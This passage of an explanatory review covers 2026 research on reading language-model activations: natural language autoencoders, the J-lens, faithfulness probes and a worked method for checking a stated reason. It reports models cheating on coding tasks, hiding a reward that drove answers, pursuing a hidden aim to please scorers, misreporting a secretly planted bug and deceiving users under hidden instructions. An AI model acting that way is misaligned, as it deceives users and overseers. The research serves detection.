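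The verbaliser can also succeed where the original model fails. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked the small model Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of a student writing in English. For almost every wording of the question, the model answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. Its activations evidently contained information that it did not report when asked directly.

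Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so it did not need this help. When Bazzani and Mossing trained the NLAs for longer, the reconstructions kept improving, but the readouts got worse at identifying the book's period and at mentioning plausible methods for maths problems.

The J-lens is a simpler tool for reading intermediate states. It is a fixed matrix, so it can't generate a made-up explanation of what a model is doing. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports using it on a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. The researchers asked the model for an ordinary credit-card validator and made its response begin with "I". At that word, the lens listed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", while for an unmodified version of the model it listed words such as "code" and "request". The list doesn't show whether the model intended to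 deceive, expected a request to deceive or was recalling stories about deception, so researchers still have to interpret it and can get that wrong.

### Whether a good reconstruction proves the description

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the text may not be accurate even if another network can rebuild the activation from it, because text can identify something without describing what it does. They use the question of which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first shows how the model got from Dallas to Austin. A network that only needed to know the state was Texas to rebuild the activation would do equally well with either phrase.

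The evidence mostly supports the readouts. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system by Chalnev, whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. Simple probes were still better at classifying the same activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim from a readout usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Deleting a false claim on a related subject also hurt more than deleting one on an unrelated subject, so a wrong claim evidently still helps the reconstruction when it is close to the subject.

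In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood tested whether readouts show the cause of an answer. Two small open models answered survey questions with and without pressure, such as a remark that most people had chosen option C. Sood then used a classifier to try to recover three facts from the words of the readouts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.992 for the model's answer and 0.814 for the option that the pressure favoured, but only 0.601 for whether the pressure had changed the answer. Probes of the same activations did better on this last fact, so the readouts had left out some information about it.

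Sood then added a sentence to each of 200 readouts from a related test, saying either that the user's opinion had influenced the model or that it hadn't. The true sentence didn't help the reconstructor more than the false one, which suggests that training had never rewarded the verbaliser for including such facts. The test is a little unfair, because the reconstructor had probably been trained on few such sentences and may not have learned to use them.

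*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim in a readout separately instead of giving the whole readout one score. This better tests whether a claim is true of the activation, but it doesn't test how the model later uses the information, which an explanation of an answer needs to include.

### Whether an intervention settles it

A better reply is to alter the activation in the way that the readout suggests and see what happens. Given "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude tends to end the next line with "rabbit", and the readout at the line break already mentions a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the readout, along with related words, and had the reconstructor turn both versions into vectors. They added the difference between the vectors to the model's activation:

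new h = h + α × ‖h‖ × (edited vector − original vector) / (size of that difference)

Here α sets the strength of the change. The line then ended in "mouse" or a rhyme for it about half the time. This is fairly good evidence that the activation contained something like a plan for the rhyme, but the edit contained the word "mouse", so it may just have made that word more likely.

Another edit avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the readout and altered the activation to match, the model gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit contained no instruction to do so. The effect is fragile, since small changes to the prompt altered the model's behaviour and the researchers couldn't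 reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation influenced the choice, but they don't accept that this makes it a belief about the reward. It could have been a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards even numbers, and the change could have affected either in the same way. They make a similar objection about test awareness. A state that responds to artificial prompts or a typical exam format would also weaken when the researchers made the prompts more realistic.

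An intervention can settle a claim if the claim predicts something that its rivals don't. The claim that a model plans to end with "rabbit" nearly meets this condition, because it predicts a particular word at a particular place. The claim that a model believes it is being tested hardly meets it, unless researchers can think of a case in which a model with that belief would act differently from one that had only noticed an odd prompt.

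In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked whether readouts help anyone predict the effect of a change. They collected surprising responses from open models and edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of results from a short function, randomNum(max, min), in 26 of 30 runs. When the researchers renamed the inputs to a and b, it made the mistake in 1 of 30 runs, so the original names had caused the error.

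They then gave another model each conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no more accurate with NLA readouts, or with either of two other tools for reading activations, than with the conversation alone. The readouts usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but included a statement that one caused the other for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that worked. This result is weak evidence about other tasks, such as finding a hidden motive, where NLAs have helped. According to Anthropic, automated investigators with NLAs but no access to the training data found the secret aim of the model that tried to please its scorers in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, compared with less than 3 per cent without NLAs. Readouts seem more useful for suggesting what to test than for predicting the result.

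### Comparing written reasoning with the states behind it

Some researchers train a classifier to tell from activations whether written reasoning is faithful. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, from October 2026, compares activations in pairs of texts on the same question, one labelled faithful and one unfaithful, with each text divided into five parts. For each part and layer, the researchers subtracted the average activation of the unfaithful texts from that of the faithful ones and used the J-lens to find the words closest to the difference. These included "text", "provided" and "statement", which suggests attention to the material in the question. The classifier then judged new texts by how strongly their activations matched these words and how the match changed across the text and layers.

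The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on faithful and unfaithful texts, was 0.749 with activations from a Qwen model and 0.737 with those from a Llama model. Guessing would give 0.5. The best competing methods scored 0.655 and 0.644, and small models given only the text did little better than guessing.

But other models wrote most of the texts, and the researchers ran those texts through Qwen and Llama to get the activations. The classifier therefore mostly used activations from one model reading another's reasoning, which can't reveal what the writing model computed and left out. For four of the five question sets, the labels were also experts' judgments of the reasoning, although Jacovi and Goldberg warn against relying on people to judge faithfulness. The method did best, with 0.852 and 0.884, on the remaining set, where the researchers knew that a hint had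 led to the answer.

Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, used activations from the same models that generated the text. They gave seven models 313 maths problems and 1,102 versions made unsolvable by missing or contradictory information. One unsolvable problem was to count the licence plates whose two letters were both different and the same, and Llama 3.1 8B calculated an answer anyway.

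The researchers trained one probe to predict whether a problem had a solution and another to predict whether Gemma would treat it as solvable. For the licence plates, the first probe predicted that there was no solution and the second that Gemma would give one, which it did. The two probes relied on clearly different directions in the activations. When the prompt warned that the problem was very likely unsolvable, only the prediction of what Gemma would say changed in 55.2 per cent of cases, and only the prediction of solvability changed in 8.4 per cent.

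Xiros and colleagues conclude that models often "know" a problem is unsolvable but say otherwise. "Know" is a little strong, because they trained the first probe on the right answers, and it may have picked up signs of a contradiction that the model never used. Pushing the activations along the two directions made a small Qwen model decline more of the unsolvable problems, but it also declined many solvable ones unless the researchers pushed only when the solvability probe passed a threshold. In Gemma and Llama, the same push changed the probes' outputs but had no measurable effect on whether the models declined, so nobody has yet tied the activation pattern to those two models' behaviour.

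### Training what a model would say if interrupted

If a model reasons with the same states that it uses for reports, then changing what it would say about a situation should also change what it does in that situation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tested this with counterfactual reflection training. Claude Haiku 4.5 worked on about ten thousand tasks and was stopped at a random point in each. Each training example then added a question, such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?", and a short reflection as the answer. The model had written these reflections itself while shown principles from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, but the training examples left the principles out. The model was trained only on the words of the reflection.

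The tests that followed included no request to reflect. In one, the model continued transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had secretly planted one. When asked for a progress report, the model could admit this (scored 0) or present the planted bug as a real one (scored 1). In another test, it played professional roles with hidden instructions to mislead the user.

| | Planted bug: dishonesty | Hidden instructions: deception |
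|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| After training | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Before training, ethical lens vectors removed | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| After training, ethical lens vectors removed | 0.22 | 0.23 |

After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" ranked higher in the J-lens before the model responded. The researchers removed the vectors for such words to see whether the improvement depended on them. With the planted bug, nearly all of the improvement disappeared, and removing the vectors had no effect on the untrained model. With the hidden instructions, only part of the improvement disappeared, and the untrained model also became more deceptive, so some of the change may be a general effect of removing ethical concepts.

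This is good evidence that the model uses some states for both reports and actions. The improvement with the planted bug depended on the vectors for words the model hadn't said. Ten thousand thoughtful paragraphs about honesty might make any model more honest, but that alone wouldn't explain this dependence.

The model's reflections described how an honest assistant would think, and training moved the model's states towards that description, so the result doesn't show that the reflections were accurate reports. Similarly, a person who keeps telling friends that they value punctuality may start arriving on time, which makes the claim true even though it was never a report. Training models to give good explanations may likewise change how they reason, for better or worse.

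### How to check one stated reason

Suppose a hospital asks a model to choose between two nurses, a man called A and a woman called B. The model writes, "B has more experience in intensive care, so I recommend B." Anyone who wants to check this reason should first turn it into a prediction. If experience decided the matter, giving both nurses the same experience should make the model recommend B less often. The checker should also name at least one rival cause, such as gender, and run each version of the prompt many times. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

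| Version of the prompt | Runs in which the model recommends B |
|---|---|
| Original | 27 of 30 |
| Equal experience | 25 of 30 |
| Genders swapped | 9 of 30 |
| Irrelevant detail changed | 26 of 30 |

Making experience equal lowers the rate by 7 percentage points, while swapping the genders lowers it by 60. Karvonen and colleagues count a change of at least 50 points as an effect and a change of at most 15 as no effect. By that rule, gender influenced the recommendation and experience, the model's stated reason, did not.

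The checker would next separate gender's direct effect on the recommendation from its indirect effect through the written reason, as Zaman and Srivastava did with hints. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) keep the response fixed, change the prompt, and measure how the probabilities of the next tokens change. Here, the checker would put "B has more experience in intensive care, so I recommend" after both the original prompt and the one with the genders swapped. The effect is mainly indirect if "B" is almost certain to follow in both cases, and partly direct if "B" becomes much less likely after the swap.

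Reading the activations is worthwhile only after that. The J-lens or an NLA might show "woman" or "female" just before the model begins to give its reason. The checker can treat this as a hypothesis and test it by replacing the activation at that point with the one from the run with the genders swapped. As a control, the checker can do the same with the activation from the run with the irrelevant change. If only the activation from the gender-swapped run changes the recommendation, gender influenced the recommendation through that state.

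| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Only changing experience matters | The stated reason is a cause, and gender is not the hidden one |
| Experience and gender both matter | The reason is true but incomplete |
| Only gender matters | The stated reason is a rationalisation, or a lie if the model could have reported the influence of gender |
| Neither matters alone | Either could be enough, or something else decided; change both together and try other causes |
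| A readout mentions gender, but replacing that state changes nothing | The information was present there, but the choice didn't depend on that copy of it |
| No readout mentions gender, but swapping the genders changes the choice | The readers missed it, or it was at another layer or token |

Even a reason that passes may be a lucky guess, because most people would expect experience to matter when choosing a nurse. To rule this out, the checker would have to apply the observer test to many such decisions, including some with unusual causes.
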